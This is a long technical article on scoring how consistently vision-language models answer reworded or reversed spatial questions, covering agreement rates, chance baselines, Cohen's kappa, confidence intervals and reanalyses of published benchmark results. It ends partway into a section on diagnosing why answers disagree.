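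Using another model to judge paraphrases gives mixed results. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judged 2,400 altered questions and found only five that had lost their original meaning. Its judgements agreed with human ones 94% of the time, but when almost every paraphrase is valid, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people most of the time. *SPARTA* (2025) found that model judges often accepted long or abstract paraphrases that read like riddles. Its remedies included defining a valid paraphrase more precisely, accepting only paraphrases that received the top score, and filtering out those whose meaning was too far from the original. A tester can check a judge by including some paraphrases known to be wrong.

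Instructions can prevent some errors in paraphrasing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to write five paraphrases of each question, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid negations. A model given these instructions could still change "Is the mug to the left of the box?" to "Does the box have the mug on its left?", which could refer to the box's own left.

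A more reliable check for spatial questions is to draw a few simple layouts, with the mug to the left of the box, to the right, in front and behind. A valid paraphrase has the same answer as the original in every layout. Since spatial tests use few relations, a tester can also write a dozen templates by hand and check each one once. The questions will be less varied, but the tester will know what they mean.

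### Using paraphrases as a baseline

Even valid paraphrases change some answers, so testing whether swapping "left" and "right" causes special difficulty requires measuring the effect of ordinary rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the change of interest with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. Repeating the same question shows how much of the variation is random rather than caused by the new wording.

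*PARC* allows a rough version of this comparison, though it didn't match the amount of text changed. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on seven datasets with 11 kinds of change, six to the question and five to the images. The language model LLaMA3-70B wrote the new questions, and the researchers checked by hand the ones meant to change the answer. In the most relevant dataset, NYU-Depth V2, the model sees two photographs and answers "Left" or "Right" to a question comparing depth, such as which bed is closer to the camera.

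The study reports consistency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, converted here to percentages where chance is 50%. Answers stayed the same, as they should, in about 90% of pairs when the question was reworded as an instruction and about 75% when it was made wordier. Answers should have changed when the new question contained "not" or used an opposite, such as "farther" for "closer", but they did so in only 53% of pairs with "not" and 33% with opposites.

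Some of that gap could come from a habit of always giving the same answer, since a model that always says "Left" passes every paraphrase and fails every reversal. Another test swaps the photographs, which also reverses the correct answer but leaves the question unchanged. The models' answers changed in about 62% of those pairs. A habit of saying "Left" would cause the same failures in both tests, so it can't explain why the models did so much worse when the question changed from "closer" to "farther".

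## Scoring agreement and working out what chance would give

A consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing would produce. Guessing can produce 50%, 25% or about 6%, depending on how consistency is scored. Accuracy also affects the score, because a model that is usually right will usually give consistent answers.

### Four scores

When a model answers two versions of a question, it can get both right, only the first, only the second, or neither. Call the numbers of such pairs n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀, and their total N. The two main scores for pairs are:

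- agreement rate = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / N
- both-correct rate = n₁₁ / N

For whole variant sets, let M be the number of sets, m₁ the number in which every answer is right, and m₀ the number in which every answer is wrong. Then:

- all-correct share = m₁ / M
- unanimous share = (m₁ + m₀) / M

Researchers use "consistency" for more than one of these measures. Zhang and colleagues mean the agreement rate, while Song and colleagues mean the both-correct rate. SpinBench also has a "Perfect Rate", the unanimous share of its four-question sets, which includes sets in which all four answers are wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the all-correct share to measure how reliably language models answer paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics.

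Calculating the both-correct rate and the all-correct share requires the correct answers (labels). The agreement rate and the unanimous share can be calculated without labels as long as each question has only two options, because two compatible answers are then either both right or both wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used a label-free measure, counting how many different answers a model gave across paraphrases of a multiple-choice question. On average, the models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions, and high consistency often came with low accuracy.

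With more than two options, a model can give two wrong answers that contradict each other. Suppose the options are left, right, in front and behind, and the mug is to the left of the box. A model that puts the mug behind the box, and then the box behind the mug, is wrong both times, so the pair counts towards the agreement rate even though the two answers can't both be true. Agreement and compatibility also have different chance levels. A random guesser with four options is right on both questions in 1/16 of pairs and wrong on both in 9/16, so its agreement rate is 62.5%, but its two answers are compatible in only 25% of pairs.

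GQA and several other early tests counted only pairs whose first answer was right, which gives a conditional score of n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀). If errors on the two wordings are unrelated, this score equals the model's accuracy on the second wording. A conditional score of 90% is therefore little evidence of consistency if the model gets 90% of the reworded questions right overall.

### A hundred pairs of questions

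An example test has 100 scenes, each with a mug and a box, and asks two questions about each scene: "Is the mug to the left or right of the box?" and "Is the box to the left or right of the mug?" The two correct answers are always opposite. The table gives the scores of five imaginary models, using the average where a score depends on chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs that agree | Pairs right twice |
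|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Always says "left" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 90% | 82 | 81 |
| 90% accurate, both answers wrong in 10 pairs | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 90% accurate, one answer wrong in 20 pairs | 90% | 80 | 80 |

The guesser gets both questions right in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both wrong in another 25%. The model that always answers "left" is as accurate as the guesser but scores 0 on both measures. A 90% accurate model whose errors are unrelated gets both questions right in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

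An agreement rate well below 50% points to a systematic habit. The model may favour one word or overlook an edit such as an added "not". Guessing on 100 pairs gives a rate below 40% less than 2% of the time. The lowest agreement rate that Zhang and colleagues report, 11.1%, is far too low to come from guessing.

A tester should score paraphrases and reversals separately, because mixing them can hide a model's habit of always giving the same answer. On 100 pairs of paraphrases, with the mug on the left in half the scenes, the answers of the model that always says "left" would agree on all 100 pairs and both be correct on 50. On 100 pairs split evenly between paraphrases and reversals, its answers would agree on 50 and both be correct on 25, the same as the random guesser's.

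On a set of four variants, the 90% accurate model with unrelated errors gets all four right 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time, compared with 0.5⁴ = 6.25% for the guesser. The guesser's answers are all right or all wrong in 12.5% of sets, because it also gets all four wrong 6.25% of the time. With eight variants, the 90% accurate model gets all of them right only 43% of the time, so scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

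Faghih and colleagues also report the share of sets with at least one correct answer, to estimate the knowledge a model has but doesn't always retrieve. This measure works better for their free-form questions, which are hard to answer by luck, than for questions with two options, such as left or right. Random guessing gets at least one of four two-option questions right 93.75% of the time.

### Allowing for accuracy

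Two of the 90% accurate models in the table have high agreement rates only because they make few mistakes. To allow for this, a tester can compare the observed agreement rate, A, with the rate that unrelated errors would produce. If the accuracies on the two wordings are a₁ and a₂, that expected rate is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The first term is the chance of being right twice, and the second is the chance of being wrong twice. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used this formula in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to test whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. The formula applies equally well to one model answering two wordings of a question.

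E is 52% when both accuracies are 60%, 68% when they are 80%, 82% at 90% and 98% at 99%. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even if a model's errors are unrelated. This accounts for at least part of the 0.89 correlation between accuracy and agreement that Zhang and colleagues found across models.

Geirhos and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number with Cohen's kappa, a statistic originally for agreement between two human raters:

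κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A kappa of 0 means the model agrees with itself as often as it would if its errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 1 means it always agrees. In the table, the random guesser and the 90% accurate model with unrelated errors both have a kappa of 0, while the model that always says "left" has a kappa of −1. If the 90% accurate model's errors always come in pairs, its kappa is 1, and if they never do, it is −0.11. SpinBench also reports a Cohen's kappa, but it compares the model's answers with the correct answers, so it measures accuracy, adjusted for the number of options, rather than consistency.

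A tester can compute kappa even if a paper reports only accuracy and the both-correct rate, B. The number of pairs right twice minus the number wrong twice, divided by N, always equals a₁ + a₂ − 1. It follows that

A = 2B − a₁ − a₂ + 1.

This makes it possible to reanalyse two results from Song and colleagues, whose accuracy figures cover both questions in each pair. They tested a VLM named LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B on scenes of simple coloured shapes, once with images and once with written descriptions and a blank image. Using the average accuracy for both a₁ and a₂ gives:

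| Input | Accuracy | Both-correct rate | Agreement rate | Expected rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 96.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.9% | −0.04 |
| Descriptions | 56.1% | 50.4% | 88.7% | 50.7% | 0.77 |

The model agreed with itself slightly more often when it had images, but its kappa was far higher with descriptions. With images, it gave only 19 wrong answers to 512 questions, but each was in a different pair and so contradicted the other answer in that pair. With descriptions, it got both answers wrong in 38% of pairs, so its answers often fitted the reverse of the real layout. This may be because the descriptions listed the objects in both directions. A model that assumed the first object listed was the leftmost or highest would reverse half the scenes and never contradict itself.

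A high kappa means that the errors on the two wordings fall in the same scenes, not that the model is accurate. A model that gets the same tenth of the scenes wrong under both wordings has a kappa of 1, while one with half as many errors, scattered at random, has a kappa of about 0.

### When kappa is unstable

Kappa can change sharply when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings, so E is 96.08%. If it gets the same two scenes wrong in both wordings, the agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1. If the two wordings share only one of those errors, the agreement rate is 98% and kappa is 0.49. If they share none, the agreement rate is 96% and kappa is −0.02, which means slightly less agreement than chance would give.

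This is an example of the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, had the same problem on rating scales where most of the ratings were the same. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI annotators classified 62,096 answers from language models and agreed on 97% of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because the category they were looking for applied to about 5% of the answers.

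If a model makes no mistakes, E is 1 and kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). This applies to five of the ten VLMs that Song and colleagues tested on images of simple shapes. Geirhos and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks on which accuracy was neither perfect nor at chance, but a tester who wants to know how a model does on ordinary scenes may not have that choice.

A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If a model gets 90% of questions right in one wording and 70% in the other, it must get only one of the two wordings right in at least 20% of pairs, so its kappa can't exceed 0.41. That limit reflects a real effect of the wording, but kappa alone doesn't distinguish this effect from scattered errors. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts, n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀, so that readers can compute all the scores for pairs.

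### From pairs to whole sets

A set of four variants contains six pairs. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, all six pairs agree. If one answer differs from the other three, three pairs agree. If two answers are right and two are wrong, two pairs agree. So at most half of the pairs agree in any set that isn't unanimous.

Let U be the unanimous share and A the agreement rate over all six pairs in every set. Since the remaining sets contribute at most half their pairs, A ≤ U + (1 − U)/2, which rearranges to

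U ≥ 2A − 1.

An agreement rate (A) of 97% implies that at least 94% of sets are unanimous. Sets that aren't unanimous still agree on at least a third of their pairs, so the unanimous share (U) can't exceed (3A − 1)/2, which is 95.5% here. When the agreement rate is this high, the unanimous share adds almost no information.

The limits are also useful for checking published results. SpinBench reports a 97.0% agreement rate and a 75.8% unanimous share for GPT-5. These figures can't both be right if they cover all the pairs in the same sets.

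The lower limit on the share of unanimous sets depends on which pairs the tester compares. If the tester compares the original question only with each of its three rewordings, a set that isn't unanimous can still agree on two of the three pairs. The limit is then 3A − 2, where A is the agreement rate, so 97% agreement gives a limit of 91%. If the tester compares only the two relation-choice questions with each other and the two object-choice questions with each other, there is no useful limit. A model that gets both relation-choice questions right and both object-choice questions wrong agrees on every pair but is never unanimous.

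Larger sets also weaken the limit. Eight variants make 28 pairs, and if one answer differs from the other seven, 21 pairs still agree. With an agreement rate of 97%, as few as 88% of sets could therefore be unanimous.

A model that answers a set of four questions by a fixed habit has a different chance level of agreement from one that guesses. In the four opening questions about the mug and the box, with the options in the order "left, right" and "mug, box", the correct options are the first, second, first and second. A model that always picks the first option is right twice and wrong twice, so it is never unanimous and agrees on two of the six pairs, or 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

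Average accuracy can stay the same while many sets of reworded questions get conflicting answers. Faghih and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when each question was scored by its most common result across all the wordings. But the original result differed from the most common one for 16.5% of questions, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others, and 30.8% of the sets of wordings contained more than one kind of result.

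### Scores computed from probabilities

The scores so far treat every answer as simply right or wrong. A tester with access to a model's probabilities can also measure how far apart its answers are, as Lee and colleagues do when they compare "left" with "not right". For each question, they divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Call the results for "left" and "right" p_L and p_R, which should add up to 1 if the two words are exact opposites. Their opposite-relation measure is the typical size of the departure from 1, or more precisely the root mean square:

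c = √(average of (p_L + p_R − 1)²).

Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.3 for one image, and gives both words 0.4 for another. The sums are 1.2 and 0.8, which both differ from 1 by 0.2, so c is 0.2. Lee and colleagues multiply c by 100 to get a score of 20, where lower is better. For the first image, the more probable answers are "yes" to left and "no" to right, which are consistent. For the second, they are "no" to both, which conflict unless the objects are aligned. The measure treats the two images alike, so it can detect a leaning too weak to change any answer, but it doesn't count contradictions.

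Before the calculation, the researchers also rescale the probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, because VLMs tend to favour "yes". Suppose a model's probabilities of "yes" run from 0.6 to 1. If it gives "left" 0.95 and "right" 0.65, it contradicts itself by answering "yes" to both questions. Rescaling turns these values into 0.875 and 0.125, which add up to 1, a perfect result. The measure therefore tests whether the probabilities contain consistent spatial information, not whether the model's answers agree.

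One VLM in the results, GLaMM, looks like a real example. Its accuracy was 47.2%, exactly what a model would get by always answering "yes". On images of two balls, it still scored 13.7 on the opposite-relation measure, slightly better than GPT-4o's 14.2, although GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.2%.

Random answers scored 44.2 on this measure, where lower is better, and always answering "yes" scored 100. Lee and colleagues write that GPT-4o was not significantly better than random, but they report scores of 14.2 with balls and 16.7 with objects such as cars, both much better than 44.2. They also measure whether a model gives the same probability to mirror-image positions, such as slightly left and slightly right of straight ahead when the question is about "in front". Always answering "yes" gets a perfect 0 on that measure.

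Without rescaling, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 for every question would also get a perfect score on the opposite-relation measure, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A tester who uses a probability-based score should work out what random, constant and undecided models would get, and report accuracy alongside the score.

### Margins of error

If a model's answers agree on 82 of 100 pairs, with one pair per scene, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 90%. Quadrupling the number of scenes would halve the interval's width.

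Adding variants is less effective. Four variants of each question give 600 pairs from the same 100 scenes, and the same formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. That figure is too low because the six pairs from a scene share one picture and four answers, so a mug that is hard to see can affect them all. If the six pairs always agreed or disagreed together, the standard error would still be 3.8 points.

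Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how to adjust standard errors for clusters of related answers. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model evaluations, Miller found that the adjusted errors can be more than three times as large as the unadjusted ones.

A simple way to make the adjustment is to resample by scene, a form of the statistical method known as the bootstrap:

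1. From the 100 scenes, draw 100 at random, allowing repeats. Keep all the answers about each scene together.
2. Compute the score on this new collection.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The range that remains is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Song and colleagues did this with 2,000 repetitions to test whether a change to a model's internal activity improved its scores. Each unit was a set of What'sUp photographs showing the same objects in swapped positions, along with all the questions about them. In each repetition, they compared the changed and unchanged models on the same units, which makes the comparison more precise because a draw with many hard scenes lowers both scores.

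The same procedure works for kappa, where it is needed more. Geirhos and colleagues warn that Cohen's original formula for the confidence interval is wrong, although influential papers still use it. They instead simulated observers with unrelated errors to find the range of values that chance would produce. That range can be wide. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and makes ten errors in each. If the errors are unrelated, it will get one question wrong in both wordings on average. Getting three wrong in both would give a kappa of 0.22, and chance alone produces three or more shared errors about 6% of the time.

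Resampling doesn't work when a model's answers agree on every pair, because every resample also has 100% agreement and the interval has no width. A model with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still show no disagreements in 100 independent scenes about 5% of the time.

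## How consistently models answer

On SpinBench, agreement rates ranged from 97% for GPT-5 to 11% for SpaceThinker-3B, but the paper doesn't specify exactly which questions these scores cover, and several of its numbers conflict. A November 2026 benchmark covers newer models. The best of them hardly ever give contradictory answers about distances, but do so more often when a question changes the viewpoint.

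### The reworded questions in SpinBench

SpinBench has 2,739 questions in seven groups. The rewordings are in one group of 636 questions about how two objects are arranged in a single image. Of these, 286 are about left and right, 198 about front and behind, and 152 about near and far. The other groups test skills such as recognising an object from another angle or working out which way it has turned.

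Zhang and colleagues generated the images for the 636 questions with a program that placed household objects, such as a mug, a banana or a Rubik's cube, at random on a table in one of nine dining rooms. The program varied the lighting and let the objects settle under simulated gravity. Most scenes also contain objects that are not part of the question, so a model can fail by looking at the wrong one.

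To remove unclear scenes, the researchers kept only objects with a visibility score above 0.8 and discarded scenes in which one object hid too much of another. They defined near and far by the vertical positions of the objects' centres in the image, which had to differ by a minimum amount. They defined left and right by the horizontal positions, but the paper gives no minimum gap for these, so some pairs may be nearly aligned. A person then checked the generated relations.

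A left/right or front/behind scene can have four questions, two offering a choice of object and two a choice of relation, like the opening questions about the mug and the box. Besides symmetric and syntactic pairs, the paper counts "cross" pairs, which combine both changes. Near/far scenes have only two questions, one asking which object is closer and the other asking which is farther.

The researchers tested 43 VLMs and ran three of them again with chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a total of 46 sets of results. They turned off the randomness in the models and shrank the images to at most 256 pixels. Using the original images, which had nearly ten times as many pixels, did not systematically improve accuracy, so blurred detail is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

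### The reported scores

GPT-5 had the highest consistency score, at 97.1%. It was followed by InternVL3-38B, an open model with 38 billion parameters, at 95.7%, and its successor of the same size, at 95.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, GPT-4o 79.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 71.7%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Within the same family, larger models were more consistent. InternVL3 scored 35.1% with 1 billion parameters, 58.4% with 2 billion, 77.4% with 8 billion and 91.4% with 14 billion. The smaller versions also made more mistakes, so these scores don't show that size improves consistency separately from accuracy.

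Two small models trained specifically for spatial reasoning, SpaceThinker-3B (11.1%) and SpaceOm (17.9%), scored lowest. Writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought) made both much more consistent, raising their scores to 53.4% and 51.6%, but this is only about the 50% that guessing would give. A third specialised model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, rose from 40.9% to 69.5% with chain-of-thought. In all three, accuracy on near/far questions rose by 17 or 18 percentage points. Accuracy on the other relation questions changed less, and for Cosmos-Reason1 it fell slightly.

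For the sets of four questions, a separate chart shows average consistency across the 46 results of 71.6% for symmetric pairs, 67.7% for syntactic pairs and 67.4% for cross pairs. The text gives a range of 66% to 68% and puts the gaps at less than three points, although the largest gap in the chart is 4.2 points. The text also describes a spread between models of about 8 to 10 points, but the overall consistency scores have a standard deviation of about 23 points. A four-point gap is weak evidence that either kind of rewording is harder, because models vary so much and there are no results for each model by kind of rewording.

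Symmetric pairs have the highest average, so a habit of choosing the first option can't be the main reason the kinds differ. In the opening set of four questions, a model with that habit fails both symmetric pairs but passes half of the other four. Some models may instead handle one form of question better than the other, which would lower agreement on syntactic and cross pairs but not on symmetric ones.

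Zhang and colleagues tested twelve people and reported their accuracy and response times, but not how consistent their answers were. The participants answered 95.6% of left/right questions correctly, 99.8% of front/behind and 81.0% of near/far. Eleven of them answered only 200 questions each, spread evenly over 51 types, so each person saw about four questions of each type and had few chances to see two versions of the same question. The twelfth answered the whole benchmark, so it should be possible to calculate a consistency score for that person.

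### Which questions the scores cover

The paper doesn't list the pairs used to calculate its consistency score or explain how the three types of relation are combined. It also doesn't give the total number of four-question sets used to calculate its "perfect rate", the share of sets with unanimous answers.

The reported scores rule out some ways of calculating consistency. If it covered all six pairs in each set of four, it could never be below 33%, yet four models score between 11% and 29%. Cosmos-Reason1 and SpaceOm have perfect rates slightly above their consistency scores (43.3% against 40.9%, and 18.4% against 17.9%). This would be impossible if both measures used the same sets, because every pair in a unanimous set agrees. The average consistency score over all 46 results is 64.0%, below the averages for symmetric, syntactic and cross pairs, so it can't be a weighted average of those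 three.

The number of sets can also be inferred from the percentages. In the appendix table, 42 of the 48 perfect rates fit a whole number of sets out of 201. The other six, including GPT-5's, fit a whole number out of 190, so GPT-5 was probably scored on a slightly different collection from most of the models ranked beside it. Both totals exceed the 121 separate sets of four that the 484 left/right and front/behind questions can make, so the sets must overlap, include other questions or come from different data.

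GPT-5's reported scores of 97% consistency and a 75.8% perfect rate are incompatible, and only the 97% fits the paper's accuracy tables. According to those tables, GPT-5 made about 13 mistakes on the left/right and front/behind questions. Even if each mistake was in a different set, about 108 of the 121 sets, or 89%, would be all correct.

Some of the confusion may come from mixing two versions of the benchmark. *AxisBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version with 2,599 questions and 37 models. The later paper still gives 2,599 as the size of the full benchmark in its human test and 37 as the number of models in some analyses. Its appendix table also lists Qwen2.5-VL-32B twice, with accuracies of 65.4% and 67.3%.

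### Testing the link with accuracy

The correlation between consistency and overall accuracy is 0.891 in the paper's text but 0.874 in a caption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inconsistency comes from poor spatial reasoning, and that a model that can't treat "A left of B" and "B right of A" as equivalent lacks "genuine spatial understanding".

The paper's accuracy figures can be used to estimate how much of this correlation follows from arithmetic alone. The table below gives seven models' accuracy on the three types of relation question, followed by two calculated agreement rates. The first is the lowest possible rate, which is 2*a* − 1 for an accuracy of *a* and occurs when no two mistakes fall in the same pair. The second is the rate that unrelated errors would produce if the model did equally well on both versions. Both calculations count every question once.

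| Model | Near/far | Left/right | Front/behind | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with unrelated errors | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 97.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 99% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94.5% |
| Molmo-7B | 95% | 84% | 77% | 69% | 75% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 73% | 72% | 51% | 63% | 53.0% |
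| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% | 63.8% |
| SpaceThinker-3B | 51% | 69% | 58% | 22% | 54% | 11.1% |

The top three models' reported consistency scores are within two points of what their accuracy alone would produce. These models are consistent because they answer nearly every question correctly, so their consistency adds almost no separate evidence about how they reason.

Molmo-7B's results show why overall accuracy is a poor comparison for consistency. Its overall accuracy was only about 50%, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted its fairly high consistency as a sign of systematic but often wrong reasoning. But Molmo was right 77% to 95% of the time on the relation questions. Its low overall score comes from other tasks, such as judging rotation, and its consistency is close to what scattered errors would produce.

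Gemma-3-27B does appear to have trouble with wording. Its reported score is ten points below what unrelated errors would produce and close to the lowest possible, so when it got one version of a question wrong, it tended to get the other right. A model that habitually gives the same answer to both versions would show this pattern.

A more serious problem is that the consistency scores in the last two rows are lower than the models' accuracy allows. A model that gets 90% of questions right must answer at least 80% of pairs consistently, but the paper reports 63.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SpaceThinker's 11.1% is also below its minimum. By the same calculation, more than half of the 46 scores are too low to come from the relation questions alone, if each question is counted once. The consistency scores may include harder questions or come from other runs.

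SpaceThinker probably does tend to give the same answer regardless of the question, even if the 11.1% figure is wrong. It got 51% of near/far questions right, about what a model would get by always choosing the same option. Such answers would show that the model failed to use the question, but not whether it had located the objects.

SpinBench is good evidence that the best models of 2025 answered simple relation questions correctly in every form, and that many smaller models did not. Its exact percentages and small differences in rank are much less reliable.

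### Two viewpoints on the same turn

All those questions are asked from the camera's viewpoint. SpinBench's questions about which way a person's head turns come in two versions, one from the viewer's perspective and one from the person's own, with opposite correct answers. The accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report on these questions is enough to show a large inconsistency.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Molmo-7B each got 97% right from the viewer's perspective and 17% from the person's own. Guessing would give 50%, so these models mostly gave the viewer's answer to both questions. If the two versions cover the same photographs, each model was right on both at most 17% of the time. GPT-5 was far more even, with 81% from the viewer's perspective and 78% from the person's.

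People also found these questions hard. They averaged 81% accuracy from the person's own perspective but only 62% from the viewer's, and accuracy varied widely between participants. The viewer's version should be easier because the answer can be read off the image, so some participants may have misunderstood the instruction.

Gemini's results also show how much a consistency score depends on the rewordings it includes. The same model scored 94.5% on SpinBench's consistency measure.

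### Linked answers in newer models

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 994 questions about 72 real rooms. A model starts with one photograph and explores the room for up to 40 steps, receiving a new photograph after each successful move. It sees only the first photograph and the eight most recent ones, along with a written record of its moves. After exploring, it answers three to five questions together and can reply that it can't determine an answer.

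Some of the questions are linked, so a model's answers to them can contradict each other. The researchers counted these contradictions for 17 of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They included a group of linked questions only if the model had answered all of them.

One type of link connects two distance questions to a comparison question. For example, a model estimates how far a kitchen's washing machine is from the oven and from the stool, then picks which of the two is closer to the washing machine. If it estimates 1.5 metres for the oven and 2 metres for the stool but picks the stool, its answers contradict each other.

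The six proprietary models gave conflicting answers in at most 2.9% of these groups, and four of them had no conflicts. This test is easy for a capable model because the model gives all its answers in one reply and can compare two numbers it has just written. Guessing the comparison would cause a conflict about half the time, and two of the smaller models, InternVL3.5-8B and SenseNova-SI-1.2-8B, did no better.

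The other type of link is closer to swapping the mug and the box. The model has to work out where a third object would be for someone standing at one object and facing another. The second question swaps the object to stand at and the object to face. Suppose a lamp is between a stool and a washing machine, off to one side. If the lamp is in front and to the left of someone at the stool facing the washing machine, it is in front and to the right of someone at the washing machine facing the stool.

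These two answers are mirror images because the lamp is between the other objects. If the lamp were beyond the washing machine, it would be in front of someone at the stool but behind someone at the washing machine. The rule therefore depends on the scene as well as the words that change.

There are four possible answers (front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right), and only one is the mirror image of any given answer. A model that guesses will therefore give conflicting answers in 75% of pairs. The table gives the conflict rates for these perspective pairs. In the last column, the model received photographs from an "oracle route" instead of exploring. This route is the shortest path that shows every object needed for the questions, and the model could see all the photographs when it answered.

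| Model | Conflicts when exploring | Conflicts on the oracle route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.1% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.6% | 84.9% |
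| VST-7B-RL | 92.5% | 94.2% |

The proprietary models conflicted in 10% to 37% of pairs when they explored for themselves, far less than the 75% expected from guessing but far more than in the distance groups. On the oracle route, the conflict rates for Opus, Sol and Sonnet on the perspective pairs fell to between 1.9% and 5.7%. Liu and colleagues report less than 2.5% for all three, but they combine the perspective pairs with the distance groups, in which these models had no conflicts. There were only 53 perspective pairs, so Sol had one conflict, Opus two and Sonnet three, too few to rank the models.

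Terra's conflict rate when exploring is low partly because it declined to answer some questions. It attempted only 61% of the answerable questions in the benchmark, and its 10.3% rate could mean 3 conflicts in 29 pairs or 4 in 39. Opus attempted every question, so its 15.1% rate covers all 53 pairs.

Opus was also more consistent than its accuracy would suggest. It got 72% of the perspective questions right when exploring. If its errors had been unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, about 45% of its pairs would have conflicted, three times the actual rate. Many of its wrong answers were therefore probably consistent with each other. Opus may have used the same wrong layout of the room for both questions, or it may have worked out one answer from the other, since it gave both in the same reply.

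Several of the weaker models did worse than guessing. VST-7B-RL, which was trained on spatial tasks, gave conflicting answers in more than 90% of pairs with either set of photographs. Random answers to 53 pairs would very rarely produce so many conflicts. These models may often have given the same answer twice despite the exchange, which always produces a conflict.

Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error rather than a separate failure. They note that no conflict occurred when all the linked answers were right, but this is true by definition, because correct answers can't contradict each other. The oracle route, which gave models every photograph they needed, provides better evidence. Opus, Sol and Sonnet had far fewer conflicts on this route, so most of their contradictions came from missing or forgotten views. Haiku, Luna and Terra still contradicted themselves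 in 13% to 26% of pairs.

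## Finding out why two answers disagree

When a model contradicts itself about the mug and the box, the two answers alone don't show why. The model may say "left" to everything, overlook part of the question, mix up the two objects, draw the wrong conclusion from correct reasoning, or fail to make out the scene. A tester can tell most of these faults apart by asking a few more questions. Checking for them in that order makes sense because always giving the same answer is the easiest fault to detect and can look like several of the others.

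The table shows the answers that four of these faults would produce in their purest form when the mug is on the left. For the last column, the tester mirrors the photograph and repeats the first question.

| Fault | Mug left or right of box? | Box left or right of mug? | Is the mug left of the box? | Is the mug right of the box? | Is the box right of the mug? | First question, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
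| None | left | right | yes | no | yes | right |
| Always says "left" or "yes" | left | left | yes | yes | yes | left |
| Overlooks the relation word in yes/no questions | left | right | yes | yes | yes | right |
| Always locates the mug | left | left | yes | no | no | right |
| Reasons correctly, then concludes wrongly | left | left | yes | no | no | right |

No single row fits a model that can't make out the scene, since it may guess or may reverse the layout every time. Real models also show these faults only some of the time, so a tester has to compare error rates over many scenes.

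### A fixed answer

A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one question right in every role-reversed pair, and its answers to paraphrases always match. In the study by Song and colleagues, the two text-only language models that had 0% consistency on descriptions of simple shapes did little better on descriptions of the What'sUp photographs. The smaller one had an accuracy of 52.86% but got both questions right in 7.63% of role-reversed pairs.

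The habit can depend on the kind of input. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM built on that smaller language model, answered both questions correctly in 85.94% of pairs when it received images of the simple shapes. Testers who change the kind of input should therefore check for the habit again.

As described earlier, reversing the option order shows whether a model favors a particular letter or a particular word. Another check is to replace the picture with a blank one and see which answer the model gives by default. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small VLMs on questions about photographs. In 64.3% of the models' errors, the wrong answer was the same one the model gave for a blank image.

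That figure overstates the habit, because with only two options many answers will match by chance. The correct answers provide a comparison. On left/right questions, 93.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors matched its blank-image answers, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers, so a preference for "left" probably caused some of the errors. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (65.8% compared with 49.9%). InternVL3-2B had no such gap, so its errors must have another explanation.

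### An overlooked relation word

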